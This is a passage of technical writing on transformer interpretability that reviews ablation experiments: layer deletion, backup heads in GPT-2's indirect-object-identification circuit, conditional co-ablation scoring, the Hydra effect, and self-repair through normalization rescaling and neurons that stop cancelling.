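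They also pruned all types of attention together, from 144 heads to 26, and BLEU fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A new model with only those 26 heads, trained from random weights, reached 28.41. So a model with few heads could achieve most of the pruned model's quality without inheriting weights from a larger one. Pruning with retraining mainly shows how few heads the task needs. To find out what spare pathways a trained model already has, researchers have to keep its weights fixed.

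### Removing whole layers

Deleting a layer removes both its heads and its MLP. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a transformer version of the single-deletion test on residual networks. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely changed perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text on average.

That average can hide serious harm. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed blocks of deeper layers from Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. The model still answered questions well until somewhere between 40% and 50% of its layers were gone, and then its accuracy collapsed. One of the tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. After brief retraining, the pruned models' average error in predicting web text grew very slowly, with no sudden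 jump, up to at least 80% of layers removed. Judged by text prediction alone, a model that could no longer answer exam questions would have looked only slightly damaged.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the effects at each depth. They studied 16 open models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and reported the main results for eight, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Without retraining, the models retained 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token.

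That range evidently leaves out the first layer. Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and spread the output across many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Three standard benchmarks, which test common-sense completion, school science and predicting a passage's last word, showed the same broad pattern of robust middle layers and fragile first and last layers.

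Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. If so, every pathway depends on this layer, because all later components take their input from the stream it prepares. Part of the damage from removing it may also come from spoofing rather than lost information.

Unlike deletion, swapping two adjacent layers keeps both running, but the one that normally comes second no longer receives the other's output. In the middle of the model, this did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that much of what a middle layer contributes does not depend on the layer just before it. A layer could still depend on one several steps earlier, and a harmless swap does not show that either layer can be removed.

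From these results and some measurements of what each layer does, Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenization. Early heads attend mainly to the last few tokens and join pieces of text into words and names. A head in layer 2 of one Pythia model, for example, carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece.
2. Feature engineering. The middle layers work out meaning. A simple classifier that reads the residual stream is best at this depth at telling whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Yet if one converts the stream into a next-token prediction at this point, the result is still very uncertain.
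3. Prediction ensembling. From about halfway, neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the converted prediction grows steadily more certain.
4. Residual sharpening. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them. Running a block of later layers twice made the model's output more confident.

Lad and colleagues suggest that the middle of the model is robust because several pathways contribute to the same output, and they mention self-repair as another possible reason. Deletion alone can't confirm either explanation, because the results would look much the same if any one middle layer contributed little to the margin for most tokens. An average also doesn't show whether the 5–28% of accuracy lost came from the same fragile predictions at every layer or from different ones each time. Lad and colleagues caution that their stages describe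 aggregate trends and that individual tokens may follow distinct paths.

### The components behind a single prediction

Predictions look far more fragile when an experimenter chooses which components to delete separately for each prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and measured which components decided individual tokens. The model has 46,080 components, each of which is a single MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels in an attention head.

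Oskin first ranked the components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit and asked how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. That number depends on how the total is defined, because many contributions are negative. Suppose five components each add 2 to a logit, 1,000 others each add 0.1, and another 1,000 each subtract 0.1. The net is 10, which the five largest components cover. But the positive contributions alone sum to 110, and the absolute values of all contributions to 210, so reaching 90% of either sum takes hundreds of components whose effects cancel in the net.

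| What the 90% refers to | Invented example | Oskin's model (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Net of positive and negative contributions | 5 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 895 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values of all contributions | 1,795 | 23,971 |

The right-hand figures come from 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. The counts differ so much because the negative contributions were typically about 20 times as large as the net. Oskin uses the signed count, 53. The other 46,027 components also contribute, but their contributions nearly cancel.

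Oskin argues that most of this cancelling activity maintains the residual stream and has little to do with the token being predicted. A fixed linear map, the same for every input, reproduces 74% of what a typical layer adds when measured by length, or about 55% by squared length, the more usual measure. When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's at the position being predicted, the top token stayed the same in a median of 92% of cases. So for most predictions, what any one layer did beyond the fixed map at that position was not needed to pick the token. This may be another reason why deleting a middle layer often does little harm.

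Oskin tested which components a prediction depends on by zeroing the largest contributors at that position, adding one more each time until the top token changed. This took a median of 13 components. Zeroing the same number at random changed the token at most 5% of the time. The 13 are necessary only as a group, and removing just one of them may leave the token unchanged. A smaller set might also be enough to change it, because the ranking is based only on direct effects and so misses components that act entirely through later ones.

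A prediction can survive the loss of a whole layer, which contains 3,840 components, but fail after the loss of 13 components, or 0.03% of the model. This is because Oskin chose the 13 for their contribution to that predicted token, while a deleted layer may contain few of the prediction's main contributors. A prediction can therefore survive most deletions even if no components duplicate each other, because its support is concentrated in a few places.

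Oskin then reversed the test, keeping a few components at the position and zeroing all the others. The kept components recomputed their outputs from what remained. A search procedure added components that supplied missing inputs until the model produced the original token, then removed any that weren't needed. The median set had eight components. Random sets of eight never produced the token, and the eight largest direct contributors did so only 7% of the time, since they often lacked the inputs that made them active. In twelve models trained by others, with up to 7 billion parameters, the median set size ranged from two to 16.

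These small sets are not complete pathways from input to output, because all the other positions ran normally and the remaining attention channels could read information that the whole model had computed there. Tracing that information back through the network and counting every component that supplied it brings the total to between 1% and 3% of the components. The test also requires only that the top-ranked token stay the same, whatever its probability.

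Necessary and sufficient sets can differ in size because of the AND and OR patterns. A chain of five components breaks if any one is removed, so all five are needed. If the five are interchangeable, any one is enough, and the answer is lost only when all five are removed. Negative contributions from the rest of the model also change these counts. Suppose eight components each add 1 logit to the margin and everything else subtracts 5, for a margin of 3. Removing four of the eight lowers the margin to −1, and the model loses the answer. If an experimenter instead zeroes everything else, the subtraction disappears, and any one of the eight can produce the answer alone. Each is therefore sufficient by Oskin's test, but none could produce the answer alone in the intact model, where everything else still subtracts 5.

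The same problem affects Oskin's most direct evidence of redundancy. When the search began from a random set of components, it often found a different sufficient set for the same prediction. About half of these pairs of sets shared at least half their members, and a fifth shared none. Oskin concludes that the predictions are overdetermined. The pairs show that different small groups can produce the same token when the rest of the position is blank. Small sets can also be found without a blank background. A related search found sets of about 18 components when the fixed maps supplied the background and 16 when it was zero. But showing that one group can take over from another in the running model would require deleting the first group, leaving everything else in place, and checking that the model still predicts the same token.

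Oskin also found that more confident predictions rested on fewer components by the signed count. This count measures how concentrated the support is, and a few strong contributors could still replace one another, so the finding does not rule out the conjecture that confident predictions have more parallel support.

One of Oskin's examples looks more like the other half of the conjecture, in which an uncertain prediction depends on a single chain. The model predicted "have" with a probability of 33%, and removing a single attention channel in layer 1 changed the answer. That channel feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds a neuron in layer 11 that strongly promotes "have". But at 33% the margin may have been so narrow that losing any sizeable contribution would have changed the answer, even if the model had other routes to it.

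## Backup heads in a known circuit

Showing that one group of components can take over from another requires first knowing which components are in each group. Researchers know this best for the John-and-Mary task, formally called indirect object identification (IOI). *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most replicated task in the field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs the task and found a circuit of 26 heads, eight of which matter mainly when other heads are missing.

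The model does the task well. Over 100,000 prompts, it scored the right name an average of 3.56 logits above the wrong one, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, so the best-known backup heads in any language model support a prediction that the model often doesn't give a high probability.

### The circuit on one sentence

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should pick the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible by path patching, which changes a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen target and keeps all other heads at their original outputs. They started with the heads that directly affect the logits and worked backwards. The table lists each head as layer.head, both numbered from 0.

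| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | What they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | second "John" | first "John" | this name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token (2.2, 4.11) | "went" | first "John" | the preceding word was "John" |
| Induction (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | second "John" | "went" | this name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | final "to" | second "John" | do not attend to "John" |
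| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | final "to" | "Mary" | raise "Mary" |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | final "to" | "Mary" | lower "Mary" |
| Backup name movers (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9) | final "to" | varies | mostly raise names, after the name movers are gone |

The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. The induction heads also detect the repetition, but less directly. An induction head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, so here it attends to "went". It can find "went" because the previous-token heads have already recorded at that position that the preceding word was "John".

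The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name movers and turns their attention away from "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and on average 59% of their attention goes to the right one. The negative name movers also attend to the right name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so limits the penalty for confident mistakes. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the corresponding head in GPT-2 medium instead lowers the logit of the wrong name, which is more helpful.

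### Which stages are serial and which are parallel

In the circuit's main stages, the model detects the repeated name, then steers attention away from it, then copies the other name. Wang and colleagues tested the second stage by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which both the identity and the position of the repeated name pointed to the wrong answer. The margin for "Mary" over "John" went from 3.55 to −3.16, a reversal to almost the same margin in favor of "John". Having several heads that copy names does not prevent this error, because they all depend on the same S-inhibition outputs.

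The chain can also fail without any intervention on the model. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompts, so that both names occurred twice. The average margin fell to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" in the same place did not reduce performance.

Within each stage, several heads work in parallel, but they are not always redundant. Wang and colleagues also ran the circuit alone, with every other head mean-ablated, and removed one class of heads at a time:

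| Removed from the circuit | Remaining margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 |
| Three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 |
| Two previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| Three name movers | 2.11 |

The paper's main text implies 3.10 for the intact circuit, so the absolute values call for some caution. The duplicate-token and induction heads are parallel routes for detecting that "John" is repeated, yet losing either one removes most of the margin. The two losses add up to 3.67 logits. Removing both routes could reduce the margin by that much only if it fell to about −1, but it stayed slightly positive when the S-inhibition heads, which both routes feed, were removed. The two routes therefore probably interact negatively, as in an AND arrangement. The name movers are the exception, since the circuit keeps most of its margin after losing all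 three.

Gong, Lu and colleagues later found the same pattern in the full model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, they zeroed whole classes of heads on prompts where the intact margin was 2.57. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin by 1.31 logits and removing the induction heads lowered it by 1.34, but removing the name movers lowered it by only 0.28. A single prediction can therefore have spare support at one stage and little at another, so it is hard to classify the whole prediction as redundant or serial.

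### How the backups came to light

Each class contained several heads, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with the three heads removed and found that heads that previously had little direct effect were now the main contributors. From these they kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a selection they describe as arbitrary.

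Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and one attends more to "John". The eighth attends to the second "John", but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it copies or subtracts that name. Only about half of the eight look capable of replacing a name mover on their own.

The negative name movers changed too, suppressing the right name less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes both this change and the backup heads' response to attention. Without the name movers' output, the negative heads attend less to the right name and the backup heads attend more. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair after the loss of head 9.9 grew as the model trained further on the task. It suggests that the number of backup heads had increased,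 but did not test this.

### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's performance when everything outside it is ablated. This measure gives no reason to include backup heads. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 logits of the full model, while a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1.

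Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two identical chains in an OR arrangement, where a circuit that includes only one chain is still perfectly faithful. They therefore added a second requirement, completeness. Let $F$ be the average margin, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. If $K$ is one of the two chains, the circuit fails while the model keeps working, and the difference is large. Removing the name movers exposes the simpler IOI circuit in the same way, because the full model has backups and the simpler circuit does not.

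The 26-head circuit passed when $K$ was a whole class of heads or a random set. It failed when Wang and colleagues built $K$ one head at a time, choosing the heads that made the most difference. The worst set they found left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original margin. Such sets mix several classes; one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The simpler circuit did about equally badly in this search, so adding the backups fixed only the failures that simpler tests reveal. Something outside the 26 heads must also affect how the model responds to damage.

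One candidate is the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact throughout. Removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the margin. The model could still do the task when any one of the other eleven was removed, but removing all eleven lowered the margin to −1.1. This drop could reflect redundancy among them or simply the sum of eleven moderate losses.

### Scoring heads by how much their importance grows

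Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking at the margin between two known names. Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, needs no right answer. It requires only a primary set $S$, the heads whose loss the experimenter wants to study. It then compares how much a candidate head $u$ matters with $S$ present and with $S$ removed:

$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

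$z_A$ is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary after zeroing the heads in $A$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in those logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts, so a change that raises every logit equally counts as zero.

A backup head has a small effect while the primary heads are working and a larger one after they are removed, so its score is positive. A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. Because $\mathcal{E}$ measures only the size of an effect, a head that opposes the right answer more strongly after the removal can also score highly.

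Gong and colleagues prove that some backups look exactly like irrelevant heads until the primary set is gone. Their example has a signal $q$ that is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not, and a backup whose output $b$ is normally 1. The logits are

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the contribution that produces the answer. With the primary heads present, $q=1$ and the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. Deleting the backup changes nothing, and the slope with respect to $b$ is zero. An unused head with the same output has the same record on both tests. Once the primary heads are gone, $q=0$ and the bracket equals $b$. The backup now supplies the whole of $w$, and deleting it removes the answer, while deleting the unused head still does nothing.

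The proof applies to any score that uses only a head's output, its gradient and the effect of deleting that head alone. It does not cover other evidence from the intact model, such as where the head attends or which heads are active at the same time.

CoAx also avoids having to test every combination of heads. The change in $u$'s effect, $\Delta_u$, equals the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of the primary set:

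$$\Delta_u=\sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subseteq S} I(R\cup\{u\})$$

The sum includes the three-way and higher terms that pairwise tests miss. With three name movers as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates, computing it takes 283 passes over the prompts beyond the intact run, compared with 567 to test each candidate with each name mover separately. However, terms with opposite signs can cancel, and the result does not show which primary head a backup replaces.

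### What takes over from the name movers

Gong and colleagues measured the direct contribution of each group of heads to the margin before and after zeroing the name movers:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rows do not add up exactly to the margin because MLP layers and other terms also contribute. The name movers had supplied almost the whole margin, yet removing them cost 0.28 logits, or 11%. (Wang and colleagues' 5% came from mean ablation and a wider range of sentences.)

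The backups roughly tripled their contribution, a gain of 1.11 logits. The other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, gained slightly more, 1.17 logits, as their combined contribution went from negative to positive. So the backups account for only about half of the compensation, and much of the rest probably comes from heads that stopped making negative contributions.

To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin fell by another 0.57 logits. That is about half the backups' direct gain, perhaps because later heads adjusted again.

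Removing both groups together gives the clearest sign of redundancy:

| Removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint loss for all eleven is 1.9 times the sum of their separate losses. With each group treated as a single component, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or +0.72 logits. The result also passes the checks that a positive interaction alone would not, because both groups support the right answer and the backups contribute more when the name movers are missing. But about half the margin remains without all eleven heads, and the model still prefers the right name on 71% of prompts, so other heads or MLP layers must provide further support. Wang and colleagues had already seen some S-inhibition heads contribute directly to the answer once the name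 movers were gone.

### How well the score finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 candidates by CoAx score and compared the ranking with the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. AUC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

CoAx reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that uses only the intact model, a version of AtP\*, and 0.603 for single ablation. Measuring each head's importance only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from subtracting the importance each head had before the removal. The exact formula matters less, since applying AtP\* in both conditions and taking the difference gave 0.938.

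A ranking with a high AUC can still have errors near the top. Four of the eight backup heads were among the first eight heads in the ranking, and about six were among the first twenty.

Several controls address other explanations for the result:

- Any comparable damage might raise the same heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and change in the output. With these as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, below chance.
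- Changes in the normalization might produce the ranking. With the normalization denominators fixed at their intact values, the AUC rose to 0.983.
- All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score that simply favoured late heads would do well. Among the heads of those layers alone, CoAx still reached 0.909.
- Zeroing might be a special case. With mean, resample and random-noise replacements, the AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974.

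Some intact-model methods do much better than 0.665 and roughly match 0.941. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers reached 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name reached 0.96. The real backups are therefore not hidden in the way the proof describes, although finding them this way requires knowing the name movers or the right name in advance. Both scores also partly reflect how deep a head is in the model, and they fell to 0.78 and 0.79 when the comparison was limited to the last three layers.

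The list of backups also favours CoAx, because Wang and colleagues compiled it by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues built a second list from attention, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. It has five heads, three of which are on the original list. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444. The second list includes only heads with weak direct contributions, so single ablation was likely to do poorly on it.

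Identifying the heads labeled as backups is easier than reproducing their effect. When the name movers were removed, the response of a circuit without backups differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding CoAx's top eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. But when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with CoAx's eight heads, the margin differed by an average of 0.99 logits from its value when they removed the listed backups instead. For random heads the difference was 1.24. They call the CoAx result a close match, which seems generous when the whole intervention lowers the margin by 1.30 logits. The match was better for the full output distribution, where the divergence was 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for random heads.

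### Other mechanisms and other models

No other circuit has a comparable list of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested CoAx against a direct measurement of repair. After removing a primary set of heads, they fixed one remaining head at a time to its output from the intact model and recorded how much further performance fell. They used four primary sets in GPT-2 small (the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), each with three kinds of prompt. They tested the induction and duplicate-token heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model has to predict the second copy.

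CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), which accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in ranks. The correlation was 0.204 for the name movers, 0.193 for the induction heads, 0.066 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. The score evidently carries some information about repair elsewhere, but it would be a poor guide to which heads perform it.

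The remaining test covered eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and removed them together with the ten other heads that CoAx ranked highest. The loss on repeated sequences was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they removed ten random heads instead, and this ratio averaged 6.7 across model families. Without Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest ratio, the average was 3.6.

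That is weak evidence for backups in these models. The test measures the total damage from removing both groups without subtracting the damage from removing the ten heads alone, so heads that were already important in the intact model would also score well. AtP\*, which never removes the primary set, averaged 6.9, and single ablation beat CoAx on three of the eight models.

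## The Hydra effect and self-repair on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by studying one kind of sentence. The model was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, and they guessed that this had produced the backups. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger model trained without dropout or any other random removal of layers. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2, but compensation doesn't require it.

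### Removing layers during factual recall

McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts that it could complete with the correct fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer, one at a time, by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. Ablating an attention layer removes all its heads at once. They measured the logit of the model's top token relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

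For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so a layer could supply much of the answer's logit even though removing it lowered that logit only slightly.

To find out what made up the difference, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In their examples, such as the ablation of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the same token, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. This response gave the Hydra effect its name, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They concede that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one layer compensates and the total effect still falls. Many later MLP layers also lowered the top token's logit less after the ablation than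 they had in the intact model.

Layer 20 may have replaced only the missing logit, or it may also have supplied information that later layers would otherwise have taken from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing these possibilities would require more detailed experiments with several ablations at once.

### Takeover and erasure

A toy model in the same paper shows why an ablation with no effect is ambiguous. An input $u$ reaches the output $y$ through a component that copies it, $x=u$, and a second component $f$ adds to the result:

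$$y=x+f(x,u)$$

Two choices of $f$ make the output immune to deleting $x$, that is, to setting it to 0:

- Erasure: $f=-x$. The second component cancels whatever the first one wrote, so $y$ is 0 with or without the deletion.
- Takeover: $f=0$ if $x=u$, and $f=u$ otherwise. The second component does nothing until $x$ is missing and then supplies $u$ itself, so $y$ is always $u$.

Only takeover needs a second pathway, because the second component has to get $u$ from somewhere other than $x$. With erasure there is no second pathway, and the first component's contribution doesn't reach the output even in the intact model. The total effect is zero in both cases, but the second component's contribution in the intact model is negative for erasure and zero for takeover.

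Both patterns appeared partially in Chinchilla. For each ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues summed the changes in direct effect across all later layers. At middle depths, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. For every attention layer past layer 13, the compensation grew by less than one logit for each logit of direct effect, so it was incomplete on average.

The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of its variation across prompts. The repair could still be modest, because this figure measures only how closely the points follow the line. The source of the compensation also shifted with depth. When the ablated layer was early, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably more. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came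 from MLPs that erased less.

So the compensation was most regular at a depth where attention layers had almost stopped taking over from one another. McGrath and colleagues still describe the 92% as variance explained by the Hydra effect, although they introduce that name for a layer that compensates and treat MLP erasure as a separate finding. The 70% also combines the two effects. It measures how much of the logit came back, and only part of that, of unknown size, is evidence for parallel pathways.

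### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and a whole attention layer is a large component to remove. Rushing and Nanda instead removed single heads and used text from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models.

| | McGrath and colleagues | Rushing and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated | A whole attention or MLP layer | One attention head |
| Models | Chinchilla 7B | Several Pythia and GPT-2 models, Llama-7B |
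| Text | 1,209 factual prompts | 1 million tokens of the Pile, fewer for the largest models |
| Logit tracked | The model's top token | The correct next token |
| Cases selected | Facts the model can supply | For most results, the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect is largest |

Their measure of repair is the one applied to head A earlier, the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

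$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head's output adds 0.5 to the correct logit and its replacement, taken from unrelated text, adds about 0. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The result can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3, because later components contributed less to the logit without the head's output. Rushing and Nanda regard this as downstream breakage and set it aside. But if the head had been lowering the correct logit, compensation would produce a negative value.

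Averaged over the million tokens, ablating many of Pythia-1B's heads hurt its predictions noticeably, but by less than the heads' direct effects. The other models showed the same pattern, mainly in the later layers, though heads within a layer differed widely. Rushing and Nanda say their plots rule out a simple rule such as "later components repair 70% of every late head".

The variation was even greater between tokens. For each of four heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted the head's direct effect against the change in the logit when the head was ablated, using 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads showed repair on average, with wide scatter across tokens. For the other two, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. One of those, head 20.14, had substantial direct effects on many tokens, and they suggest that later components may repair its ablation almost completely.

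On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it raises that logit by 0.1, the self-repair is 0.6, and the model does better without the head. An average can hide this, because repair of 60% on every token has the same mean as repair of 0% on half the tokens and 120% on the rest. The scatter in these plots looks more like the second case.

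### Rescaling by the final normalization

Some attention heads in the last layer of the Pythia models showed self-repair. These models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the last layer's heads. Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of the repair.

Let $S$ be the size that the normalization divides by in the intact run, and $S'$ the size after the ablation. If no other component changes, the correct logit changes by

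$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Subtracting the change in the head's direct effect leaves the part that counts as repair:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\big(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\big)$$

The second bracket is what remains of the logit without the head, and the first is positive if the stream shrinks.

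Ablating a head that strongly supports the correct token usually shrinks the residual stream, because the head tends to write in the same direction as other components that support that token. A replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to point in that direction and restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

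Small changes in size matter because they apply to the whole logit. If the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and a head adds 0.5 to a correct logit of 10, removing the head leaves 9.5, and rescaling restores 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, more than a third of the head's contribution. If the correct logit is 1, rescaling restores only 0.01. The same shrinkage therefore produces more self-repair when the logit is high, even with no second pathway involved. An experimenter who found more self-repair on confident predictions would have to rule out this rescaling effect before attributing the repair to a second pathway.

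Rescaling also cannot restore the original top answer if removing a head changes it. Apart from constant terms, rescaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so the order of the tokens does not change. If removing a head puts "John" ahead of "Mary" under the old normalization, "John" is still ahead under the new one.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They calculated the share for each token, then set negative values to 0 and values above 100% to 100%. For example, shares of −50%, 10% and 300% would average 37% instead of 87%. The first adjustment raises the average and the second lowers it. They advise treating the result as a sign that the mechanism exists and not putting much weight on the number. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper elsewhere loosely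 calls it a share of self-repair. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect, and rescaling provides 30 of those 60 percentage points, then rescaling accounts for half of the self-repair.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that the normalization matters for ordinary heads. They calculated how subtracting each head's output from the final stream changes the correct logit in GPT-2 small, once with the old normalization and once with a new one. Over 1,000 stretches of text, the two results differed by an average of 49% of the size of the second (95% interval 30% to 66%). This average is large, but it ignores signs, so it includes tokens where the change in normalization made the loss worse. Subtracting the output is also zero ablation, which tends to shrink the stream more than other kinds of ablation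 do.

Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor in place of each normalization, which made their predictions only slightly worse. The difference fell to zero, as it must when the divisor is constant. They didn't measure self-repair in these models, but doing so would show how much self-repair remains when rescaling is impossible.

Ahmad and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict the 30% figure. In three models asked whether a statement is true, they changed the output of one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict and recorded how one later neuron in each model responded. Rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of any response, and in half of the twelve comparisons it would have moved the later neuron in the opposite direction from the observed change. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the margin on true statements by 1.42 to raising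 it by 1.22, which rescaling cannot do because it multiplies by a positive number.

The two results come from different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the first neurons' signal with the signal from the opposite statement, or an exaggerated version of it, rather than deleting it. Suppose a neuron writes +1 along a direction where the rest of the stream has almost nothing. Deleting that signal shortens the stream, replacing it with −1 leaves the length about the same, and replacing it with −3 makes the stream longer. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletions cause rescaling and recommend holding the normalization fixed in deletion experiments. Their percentage also measures one chosen neuron's response, while Rushing and Nanda's measures recovery of the correct logit.

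### Neurons that stop cancelling

The second mechanism is McGrath and colleagues' erasure, traced to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's −0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The head's direct effect was 1, so the other 0.7 counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The negative name movers in the John-and-Mary circuit are attention heads that do something similar.

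This works only if the neuron responds to the head. If some earlier component drives both, removing the head leaves the neuron's −0.7 in place and lowers the output by the full 1 logit.

Like erasure in the toy model, anti-erasure needs no spare pathway, and one could say that the direct effect overstated what the head was adding to the answer. (Ahmad and colleagues argue that this opposition is already present in the undamaged model and accounts for self-repair more generally.)

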